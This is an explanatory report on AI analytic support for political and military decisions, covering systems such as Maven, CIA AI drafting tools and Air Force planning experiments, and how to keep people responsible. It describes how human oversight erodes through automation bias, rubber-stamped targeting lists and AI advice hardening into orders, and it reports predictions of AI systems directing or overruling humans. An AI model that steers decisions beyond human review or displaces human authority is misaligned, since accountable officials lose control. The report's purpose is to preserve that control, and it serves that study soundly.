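# Using AI to support analysis for political and military decisions while people stay responsible

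## What AI analytic support is and where it is used

AI analytic support means using artificial intelligence to analyse information or propose options for a decision-maker. In government and the armed forces, the decision-maker is the minister, official or commander with the legal authority to choose, and the decision may concern a war, a crisis or the security of the state. The software is usually called an AI decision-support system. Such systems sort satellite images, translate intercepted messages, draft assessments, rank possible targets and compare plans. Some use computer vision to find objects in images. Others use large language models, which are trained on text and can summarise, answer questions, draft and reason in words.

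The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC, defines decision support systems as computerised tools whose outputs (analyses, recommendations and predictions) inform human decision-making, which includes much ordinary software. Armed forces have had such tools for decades, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a fixed formula and gives the same answer every time. An AI system extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, so it can handle material that no formula covers, such as hours of drone video, but how it gets from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps, and they find many instances where the software appears to have weakened the person's role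 in the decision.

### One question, from tasking to decision

Suppose a foreign army is gathering near an ally's border, and a defence minister wants to know whether it will attack within a month. Intelligence services answer such questions through the intelligence cycle of tasking, collection, assessment and dissemination. American agencies have worked this way for more than 80 years, according to *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal.

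In tasking, officials turn the minister's question into things that collectors can look for, such as fuel deliveries, field hospitals or cancelled leave. A language model can propose these indicators, and if it does, it has already influenced what the collectors will watch.

In the collection stage that follows, satellites photograph the border, listening stations record radio traffic and case officers question their agents. This produces more material than analysts can review. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, uses this figure to show why the armed forces turned to AI for the first pass. The software counts vehicles and flags objects of interest for analysts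 to examine. Analysts may never look at anything it fails to flag.

In the assessment stage, analysts weigh every kind of intelligence available and reach a judgment, known as an all-source assessment. They might conclude with moderate confidence that an attack is likely. A language model can summarise the reports, suggest rival explanations (the army may be exercising or bluffing) and draft the main judgments.

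In dissemination, the finished paper goes to the minister. AI can shorten it, adapt it for different readers and help officials work out which allies may see it. Even when people do all the work, some of the reasoning is lost at this stage. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the document does not include the alternatives an analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. The article presents AI as a possible remedy, because well-designed tools could record each step in a log that others can search and audit. A busy minister might not open the log.

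Grunspan and colleagues expect collection, analysis and dissemination to happen at the same time instead of one after another. They foresee three phases. In the first, AI automates routine work and officers check its output. In the second, it helps to form hypotheses. In the third, it monitors world events and develops strategies, while people keep oversight and make the final decision. The three authors write in their own names, and they say their proposal depends on substantial further advances in the technology.

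If the minister decides to reinforce the ally, a military staff plans how to do it. Planners work out what the order requires and what forces, roads and time they have. They draw up several options for carrying out the order, called courses of action, test each against the enemy's likely responses, compare them and present them to the commander, often with a recommendation. The commander picks one and the staff turns it into orders. Nadibaidze and colleagues list early warning, simulation and the analysis of courses of action among the uses that armed forces plan for AI at this level. If fighting starts, staff also carry out targeting, a cycle in which they designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve the things or people to attack. AI can be used at every step of that cycle, and its use is easier to document in targeting than elsewhere.

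### Support systems and weapons that attack by themselves

AI analytic support differs from an autonomous weapon system, which US policy, in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, defines as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, explains the related terms. When the human is "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets alone. When the human is "on the loop", the weapon does the same, but an operator monitors it and can halt the attack. When the human is "in the loop", as the *Defense Primer* (2020) defines it, the weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This last class includes fire-and-forget missiles, which steer themselves towards a target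 that a person chose.

A decision-support system produces a list, a map, a paragraph or a plan, which a person then acts on or ignores. The system carries out no attack itself, so a human is always formally in the loop. But that phrase covers only who selects the target and who can stop the attack, not where the selector's knowledge came from. It applies equally to an officer who has studied a building for a day and to one who is approving the ninetieth entry on a ranked list that morning. Meaningful human control is a stricter standard, which requires that the person have the knowledge, the time and the power to change the outcome.

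Diplomats have spent years on autonomous weapons and much less time on software that advises people. According to the Congressional Research Service, the definitions in the US directive depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. This leaves a gap for systems that only make recommendations. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) finds that decision-support systems raise some issues that diplomats have missed or barely explored in the weapons talks. It recommends that states apply what they have learned about oversight and legal compliance from the weapons debate, and consider whether these systems need their own negotiating process.

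Responsibility is also distinct from political accountability. Responsibility is a person's duty for a decision and their liability to blame or punishment for it. Political accountability is a government's obligation to explain its decisions to a legislature, courts and voters, and to face consequences. Suppose a colonel approves an air strike on a warehouse that software has marked as an arms depot, and the warehouse turns out to hold grain. The colonel is responsible for the approval, and a military court may ask what the colonel checked. The defence minister, who had never heard of the warehouse, has to explain to parliament why the armed forces rely on that software, and may lose office over the answer. The minister would still have to give that explanation if a court cleared the colonel.

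According to the ICRC, humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions on the use of force. In a submission to the United Nations, it added that the people using an AI system must comply with the law, and that such tools must support human decisions without hindering or replacing them.

### The Maven Smart System

The military system with the fullest public record is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Defense Department. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort drone footage with computer vision. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

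Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents in a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has since grown. Vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Analysts review the labels. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After someone orders the strike, staff can watch the result in the same interface.

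Much of the gain comes from simple data handling. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled in March 2026 that his staff once spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

Language models came later and do a different job. In late 2024, Palantir and the AI company Anthropic brought the model Claude to the classified networks on which Maven runs. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can now ask the system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Unlike identifying a vehicle in a picture,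 as a vision model does, ranking targets by importance requires a judgment about what matters in the war. Staff officers used to make that judgment.

The model behind an analytic tool can also change. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the company's refusal to lift its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it and reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google. The model may therefore be replaced without any visible change to the tool's interface.

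The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

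That is a hundredfold reduction in labour, if the two cells did comparable work. But Scarlet Dragon is an exercise in which units begin with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a war. Probasco's team interviewed people who had built and used the system and watched one development exercise in June 2023, and the study withholds operational detail because the system is in service. It reports that 20 people kept pace, but not how often either cell was wrong. The speed figures that CSIS collects have the same gap. One is an anonymous official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates to support this.

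Army leaders hoped to go further, according to Probasco, and make a thousand good decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Use of Maven has grown very quickly. American forces used it in the Kabul airlift of 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022, and NATO acquired a version in March 2025. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users that May. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official telling a conference that there were about 50,000 by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, accounts for much of that rise. With Maven's help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The strike on a school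 in Minab took place on the first day of the campaign. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026) reports Palantir's position that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a stable line in the defence budget. He also called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of strategy. A wider licence for the US Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Poland has also signed a contract for Maven (Adamowski, 30 November 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

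### Intelligence agencies and political leaders

Intelligence agencies disclose less, and the most informative recent statement is a speech that Michael Ellis, deputy director of the CIA, gave on 9 April 2026. Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the fullest account of the agency's plans, reports that the CIA will build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards and flag trends. Ellis said the tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but the agency expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

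Accounts differ on how independently AI produced that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement, and says the coworkers will be on every analytic platform within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising a Politico story, calls the report "fully autonomous". Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. None of the three gives the report's subject or readers, or mentions whether an analyst checked it before it went out. Presumably somebody set the question and officers, or machines under their direction, gathered the material, so the safest reading is that no person wrote the text. That is still a real change, because when the evidence does not support a claim, an analyst usually finds out while drafting it.

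Drafting key judgments is also hard to separate from thinking, because an analyst who starts from a fluent draft has to notice what is missing from it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The CIA's leadership is going ahead despite such concerns. In June, its director told an industry audience that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and added that "only people can decide which path to follow" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*).

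Less public information is available about Britain, where neither of the main assessment bodies seems to have given an account comparable to Ellis's speech. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials in the Cabinet Office, agrees all-source assessments for ministers, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation supplies the staff who draft them. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but MI6 mainly collects intelligence, so its practice is a poor guide to how the assessment staff work.

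A few political leaders have used chatbots themselves. Ulf Kristersson, as Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. His office said that no security-sensitive information went into them. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. No comparable record shows a cabinet consulting a language model on the use of force. AI is more likely to reach a cabinet indirectly, through a briefing paper that it has helped to sift, summarise or draft.

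Ministers have always relied on other people to select the information they receive. *AI and expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret for them, because they cannot watch the missile site or sit in on the foreign cabinet themselves. With AI, the service in turn delegates part of this work to software whose selections its own analysts may not have examined.

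In the case of the army on the border, the minister eventually receives three courses of action. By then, software may have suggested which indicators to watch, chosen which images analysts saw, summarized the reports and generated the first list of options. The minister can choose any of the three or none, and is responsible for the decision. But if a better option was dropped early, or the summary left out a conflicting report, nobody in the room knows to ask for it.

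## Choosing the machine's tasks and the decisions kept for people

In the border crisis, software was used in almost every stage before the minister's choice, though nobody had decided that it should be. This can easily happen when one office buys a tool to sort images and another starts drafting with a language model. An institution that wants people to stay responsible has to divide the work between software and people deliberately, one judgment at a time. Answering the question "will they attack within a month?" requires some judgments that software makes faster and better than an analyst, and others that nobody should hand to it.

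### Five questions for each judgment

Staff start by listing what someone has to judge. For the army on the border, that would be how many vehicles are there, whether fuel has moved forward, how the build-up compares with last year's exercise, what the other side's leader intends, how fast reinforcements could arrive, whether sending them would deter an attack or provoke one, and how much risk of war the government will accept for an ally. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which an American think tank produced with an Australian partner, recommends that managers break down the whole analytic process in this way to find what they can automate. Staff then ask five questions about each item.

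A task for the machine should be well defined, so that two people with the same material would agree on what counts as an answer. Counting tanks is well defined, but "Is the situation getting worse?" is not until somebody specifies what would have to get worse.

Questions differ in whether anyone can check the answer, and how soon. A second analyst can recount tanks in minutes. Analysts will find out whether an army attacks within a month, but too late to help the minister. Nobody can ever fully check whether reinforcements deterred an attack, because the army may never have meant to attack.

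Whether a task suits a machine depends partly on whether data exist from similar situations. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston. The model might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A vehicle detector trained on desert images may also work poorly in a snowy forest.

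Whether to give a task to a machine depends partly on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it. An irrelevant search result wastes a minute. A wrong vehicle count may delay a warning, but the next satellite pass can correct the count, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building.

The answer involves a choice of values if two well-informed people could agree on every fact and still disagree, because one gives more weight to the ally's safety and the other to avoiding war.

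Software can do a task that is well defined, quick to check and similar to past cases, as long as mistakes would do little harm. People can check a sample of its work. If the answer is hard to check or the data are thin, software can still search, calculate and suggest explanations, but an analyst should make the judgment and be able to defend it without citing the software. If nobody can undo an error, a named person should decide before anything happens, however accurate the software is. Decisions about values stay with whoever has the authority to make them for the country.

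Better models will change some of these answers, so the institution should review the list at fixed intervals and whenever a supplier replaces the model. The answer about values will stay the same, because a minister with a more accurate forecast of how many soldiers would die must still judge how many deaths the alliance is worth.

Staff also need to look at the list as a whole, because many small, sensible delegations can add up to a large one. War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, describes a "triage trap" in which AI-enabled workflows determine which options a commander sees. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for a London defence institute, offers a possible case from Gaza. The Israeli army used a system called Lavender to identify people it believed had links to Hamas. Foot soldiers were easier to find than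 senior commanders, and they soon dominated the lists of people to attack. If that account is right, foot soldiers became the priority because the system could find them quickly, without anyone having to decide that they mattered most.

### What a system can predict

Probasco and colleagues wrote their report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to help commanders decide when to use such systems. It covers a system's scope, its data and how people work with it, and includes four warnings about scope.

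One concerns changes of context, as in the Houston example. People often don't notice when they are using a system outside the conditions it was trained on. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

Flexible tools with no clear limits pose another problem. A chatbot that answers in ordinary language seems able to do anything, so people use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes plans and sends commands to uncrewed vehicles. Narrow tools can also end up being used by people they weren't designed for. Software that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer is unsuitable for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot what the summary missed. Usage logs can reveal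 these problems because they record who is using a tool and for what.

The distinction between physical events and human behaviour matters most in a crisis. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys well-understood laws and the data apply directly. Weather also obeys physical laws and has long been measured, yet forecasts are reliable only a week or so ahead. Uprisings and invasions are much harder to predict because motives are visible only through words and actions, people may be lying, and there are at most hundreds of past cases. Probasco and colleagues therefore want extra scrutiny of any predictive system unless its predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They add that few military models of anything other than physics have ever been adequately validated, although armed forces use them anyway to structure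 their thinking.

CSET's last warning, published in April 2025, is that some uncertainty remains however much data is collected. A thousand tosses will show that a coin is fair but not how the next toss will land. Predicting whether an enemy leader will attack is similarly hard when the leader has not yet decided. Models now summarise and plan much better than they did when the warning was published, but this does not give them more past invasions to learn from or let them report a decision that the leader has not made.

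An adversary's behaviour depends partly on physical limits, and analysts can use this. An army needs fuel, ammunition and bridges whatever its leader intends. Software can therefore help a lot in judging whether the army could attack before a given date, which is largely a matter of lorries and railways. A careful institution gives the machine that question about capability and leaves analysts to judge whether the leader intends to attack. Officials appear to be comfortable with this split, since they trust AI more to detect things than to explain causes. Brookings (2020) argued in economic terms that as machine prediction gets cheaper, the human judgment that has to accompany it becomes more valuable.

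### The DASH experiments

Proposing courses of action involves both kinds of question. Physics determines whether an aircraft has enough fuel to reach a target, but not how the enemy will respond. In 2025, the US Air Force tested software for this work in three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software teams had a week or two to build a tool for one narrow step, and military crews worked through simulated combat problems. Most of the published results come from Deb Henley, a public affairs writer for the wing that hosts the experiments, so they are the organisers' own account of their success.

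DASH 1 tested software for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes how American and Canadian battle managers first handled a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often as they did. Because the crews always used the software second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

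In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, seven teams built tools that match a weapon to a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes to read the options for one problem.

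Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people were. A general on the programme was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software made ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to make three. That made the software about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The two accounts are compatible if people also made mistakes. In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent, which suggests that some errors were systematic and easy to fix once found.

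In DASH 3, the crews, which now included British officers, had to plan whole sequences of action with supporting aircraft, refuelling and electronic warfare. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid, while the best software tool took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent.

The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, explained much of that gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their training, giving them about 20 pages of new material and an hour of problems across several domains, under constant pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the winning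 tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People also had to simulate the weather by hand. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, and neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind the percentages. DASH 3 therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that, with well-prepared data and a bounded problem, good software can plan faster and more reliably than stressed people who are new to the task. The experiment did not compare the software with an experienced joint staff. Its headline figures also do not show how well people and software plan together, and such combinations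 often do worse than the better of the two alone. Someone would still have to find the 3 per cent of the software's plans that fail, and crews who got half of their own plans wrong may not be the right people to do it.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked all three steps in one experiment. One captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one used to take (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Accuracy will matter more than speed here, because errors compound across linked steps. If each of the three steps were right 90 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right 73 per cent of the time.

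A further sprint moved towards harder problems. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund on giving crews ambiguous problems in which they must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. The article gives no validity figures, which would be hard to produce without a right answer to score against.

### Five ways to share the work

Once the institution knows which judgments software can contribute to, it has to choose how people and software will share the work. Five models cover most cases, and one ministry may use all of them for different judgments. The last model uses an agent, which is an AI program that carries out a task of many steps without a prompt for each.

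| Model | Who frames the question | Who can stop the process | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | The analyst, one query at a time | The analyst, by asking nothing more | The analyst treats an empty result as proof that nothing exists |
| Drafting assistant | The analyst sets the topic, but the draft sets the emphasis | The analyst, by discarding the draft | The analyst polishes the text and overlooks what it left out |
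| Second opinion | An analyst who already has a view | The analyst, who can ignore it but should record why | It becomes a formality, or analysts stop forming their own view first |
| Delegated analyst | A person sets the main question, and software chooses the sub-questions and sources | The person who set the task, at agreed checkpoints | The reviewer sees the conclusion without the route to it |
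| Supervised team of agents | A person sets a standing goal, and agents set tasks for one another | A supervisor who notices a problem in time and has a working way to halt the agents | Agents build on each other's errors, and no person has seen the whole |

The biggest change comes when an institution moves from using AI for second opinions to using it as a delegated analyst. A search result, a draft or a second opinion has no effect unless a human analyst uses it, so the process stops if that analyst is tired or distracted and does nothing. Delegated work continues in the same situation because it stops only when somebody intervenes. An institution that moves to delegated analysts or agent teams therefore needs fixed points at which the work stops automatically and waits for a person.

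The CIA's announced "coworkers" are drafting assistants. Defense One reports that the agency also expects to have teams of agents within a decade, and these belong to the last model. As an example of the second opinion, Probasco and colleagues cite REASON, an American research programme whose software is meant to evaluate and challenge analysts' conclusions. A second opinion suits questions about intention particularly well. A poor suggestion takes up a few minutes of the analyst's time, while a good one may expose an assumption everyone in the office shares.

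### Centaurs and minotaurs

Writers on military AI disagree about who will be in charge when people and machines work together. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a person directs a machine. His example is an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun could fire on its own, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

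Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect AI to direct people in military teams. They call such teams minotaurs, after the Greek monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They argue that AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at physical work, so armed forces will find it easier to automate choosing a target than loading a gun. In Amazon's warehouses, algorithms already decide which items people fetch. In battle, an AI that draws on drones, satellites and intercepts will often have more information than the soldier it advises. Ignoring its advice then puts comrades at risk, so soldiers gradually come to treat the advice as an order.

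Sparrow and Henschke find strong moral arguments for teams in which a machine commands soldiers, because such teams may win battles and prevent friendly fire. They also find it disturbing that a machine would send people to their deaths. One objection, drawn from Kant, is that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human generals also use soldiers as means, but they do not think this removes the unease. They expect the law to hold someone higher up the chain of command responsible.

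Their argument about robots has little bearing on a ministry, because its staff do not load guns, but their argument about advice turning into orders applies fully. An officer who collects what the system requests, tidies the result and signs it is part of a minotaur, even if the organisation chart puts the officer in charge. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the gun Scharre uses as a model is also part of a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to contradict it. Records can be used to test that suspicion. If a system is wrong in one case in ten and its operators reject one recommendation in a hundred, they are letting through at least nine in ten of its errors.

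Sparrow and Henschke concede that the contrast is overdrawn and depends on where one draws the boundary. An AI squad leader might answer to a human captain, and an AI general to an elected government. Most governments say they want the arrangement Scharre describes, and Sparrow and Henschke explain how an institution could lose it without deciding to.

### Decisions kept for people

A reserved decision is one that the institution's rules require a person to make, even when software could produce an answer. Four such decisions belong on almost any institution's list.

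The clearest commitments concern the use of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision itself. Both are political statements, without inspections or penalties. The 2022 wording is broader because it includes informing the decision. This matters because a president with a few minutes to respond to a false warning of incoming missiles is formally in control, but the decision depends on the warning.

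The resort to force is the decision to go to war or use armed force against another state. Constitutions assign this decision to a president, a cabinet or a parliament. Software could take over part of it by accident, for example if a ministry approves an automatic response to drone incursions and that response starts a war before ministers have met. Keeping the decision with people therefore means reviewing every automatic response that could start a war.

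Proportionality, a rule of the law of war, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building and how far the blast will reach. The law has no formula for weighing the deaths of a family against the destruction of a radar station, so a commander has to judge what is excessive and answer for that judgment.

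A lawful strike can still be a mistake. In British targeting practice, according to War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. In the article's hypothetical case, an enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths is in a compound near a cultural site and is about to leave for an unknown place. Striking him would be legal, but it would almost certainly end the secret ceasefire talks he is taking part in. More computing power would sharpen the estimates of each option's consequences, but it would not show how to weigh a dangerous man's escape against the chance of a ceasefire.

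Acceptable risk is the easiest of the four to give away, because it is often determined by a software setting. Suppose a detector scores each object on how likely it is to be a missile launcher and shows analysts only those above 80 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 60 would produce more false alarms and fewer missed launchers. Whoever chose 80 decided how many missed launchers the country would accept, and that person may have been an engineer at the supplier. A list of reserved decisions should therefore include such thresholds and name the official who set each one.

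### The case for delegating more

One drawback of reserving decisions for people is the time they take. On the first day of strikes on Iran, one person making every decision in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. War on the Rocks concludes that no armed force can keep its present form of oversight and also get the full military advantage of AI. It recommends that governments agree now on which judgments stay human, then use AI to strengthen the review of the rest, for instance by having a second system challenge every targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

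Another argument for using machines is that they can cover more evidence. SCSP observes that human analysts collect and weigh most evidence by hand, which makes them more likely to miss the item that contradicts their main argument. It criticises managers who ban language models or confine them to summaries, and urges these managers to plan for what the models will be able to do in three to five years. Human error is probably the strongest argument. If software makes fewer mistakes than tired officers do, insisting that officers do the work will lead to more deaths, including those of civilians.

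These arguments are persuasive where we can measure whether people or software make fewer mistakes. They support giving software much of the detection, translation, route planning and cross-checking that people do now. Choices between values have no error rates to compare. The argument from speed deserves more suspicion, because armed forces often set their own pace. An incoming missile requires a response within seconds, so navies agree in advance on the conditions for responding. The US Navy's Close-in Weapon System can fire by itself, but crews enable that mode only under strict conditions. A bombing campaign seldom has such a deadline, and a commander who cannot review a thousand targets a day can strike fewer. Brookings adds that automating parts of a decision can make it harder for an organisation to reach any decision.

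In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about the same issue on a larger scale. Axios, citing its sources, reported that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should take over some human decisions, and that leaders of other AI companies objected. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. The same article also reports that he said in February, about life-critical cases, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems that would be leaders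 and order humans around.

Amodei's answer relies on a distinction between governing and performing a specific task, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* sets out at length. He thinks that handing governing to AI would be a terrible idea even if AI governed more efficiently, for the same reasons that count against autocracy. The companies compete, and each has commercial reasons to sound reassuring, but their positions on the principle are close. They leave open where tasks end and governing begins. Military decisions are hard to classify because choosing which building to bomb is both a specific task and an exercise of the state's power to kill.

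The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the firmest official position. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A defence ministry that adopted the principle would still have to work out what it requires for each judgment.

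### A task table for the border crisis

The table applies the five questions to the army on the ally's border. Another ministry might fill in some cells differently, especially those on data, which depend on how well it knows that army.

| Judgment | Well defined? | Can anyone check it? | Data from similar cases? | Cost of an error | Choice of values? | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
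| How many armoured vehicles are in the area? | Yes | Yes, in minutes | Many, if they match the terrain and season | Late warning; the next images can correct it | No | Software counts; analysts check a sample, including images it did not flag |
| Which intercepts mention fuel, hospitals or cancelled leave? | Mostly | Yes, a linguist can | Many, but code words defeat them | A missed message may never resurface | No | Search tool; a linguist reads every message that the assessment cites |
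| When could the army be ready to attack? | Yes | Partly, against road, rail and fuel capacity | Good on movement, thin on this army at war | Late warning; staff can revise it daily | No | Software calculates; logistics analysts set the assumptions |
| Is this an exercise, a bluff or preparation for war? | Partly | Only afterwards | Few, and the enemy may be deceiving | Surprise attack or needless alarm | No | Analysts judge first; software gives a second opinion |
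| What are the options for reinforcing the ally? | Partly | Feasibility yes, effects no | Mostly from exercises | A missing option is hard to notice | Some | Staff and software draft separately; planners test every option |
| Would reinforcements deter or provoke? | No | Never fully | Few and disputed | Possibly war | Some | Analysts advise and record dissent; the minister judges |
| How likely must an attack be before troops go? | No | No | Does not apply | Grave in either direction | Yes | Reserved for the minister, who also approves warning thresholds |
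| Should the country use force? | No | No | Does not apply | Nobody can undo it | Yes | Reserved for the cabinet, and for parliament where the law requires |
| If fighting starts, would a strike do excessive harm to civilians? | A legal test without a formula | Casualty estimates only | Some on blast effects, few on who is present | Nobody can undo it | Yes | Software estimates harm; the commander decides with legal and policy advice |
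| Should nuclear forces change their alert level? | No | No | Almost none | Possibly catastrophic | Yes | Reserved for the head of government; people verify any warning through independent sources |

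## Testing a system before it advises on a crisis

The task table gives software several jobs in the border crisis, from counting vehicles to offering a second opinion on whether the army is bluffing. Before any of that work reaches the minister, the ministry needs evidence that the system can do each job. A model's general test scores won't provide that evidence, because the ministry will use a particular combination of model, instructions, documents and search tools, and changing any of these can change the advice. Testers should therefore try the whole combination on one job at a time. They should write down beforehand which results would block its use, because once a ministry has paid for a system and its staff are used to it, almost any result can look good enough.

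### Accuracy against the present staff

Testers give the same past questions and material to current analysts with their usual tools, to the system alone, and to current analysts using the system. Specialists mark the papers without knowing who or what produced them, and count false statements separately from important omissions. The comparison between analysts with and without the system matters most, because the ministry will choose between those two options. The analysts need to work on their normal subject, unlike the crews in the DASH 3 experiment.

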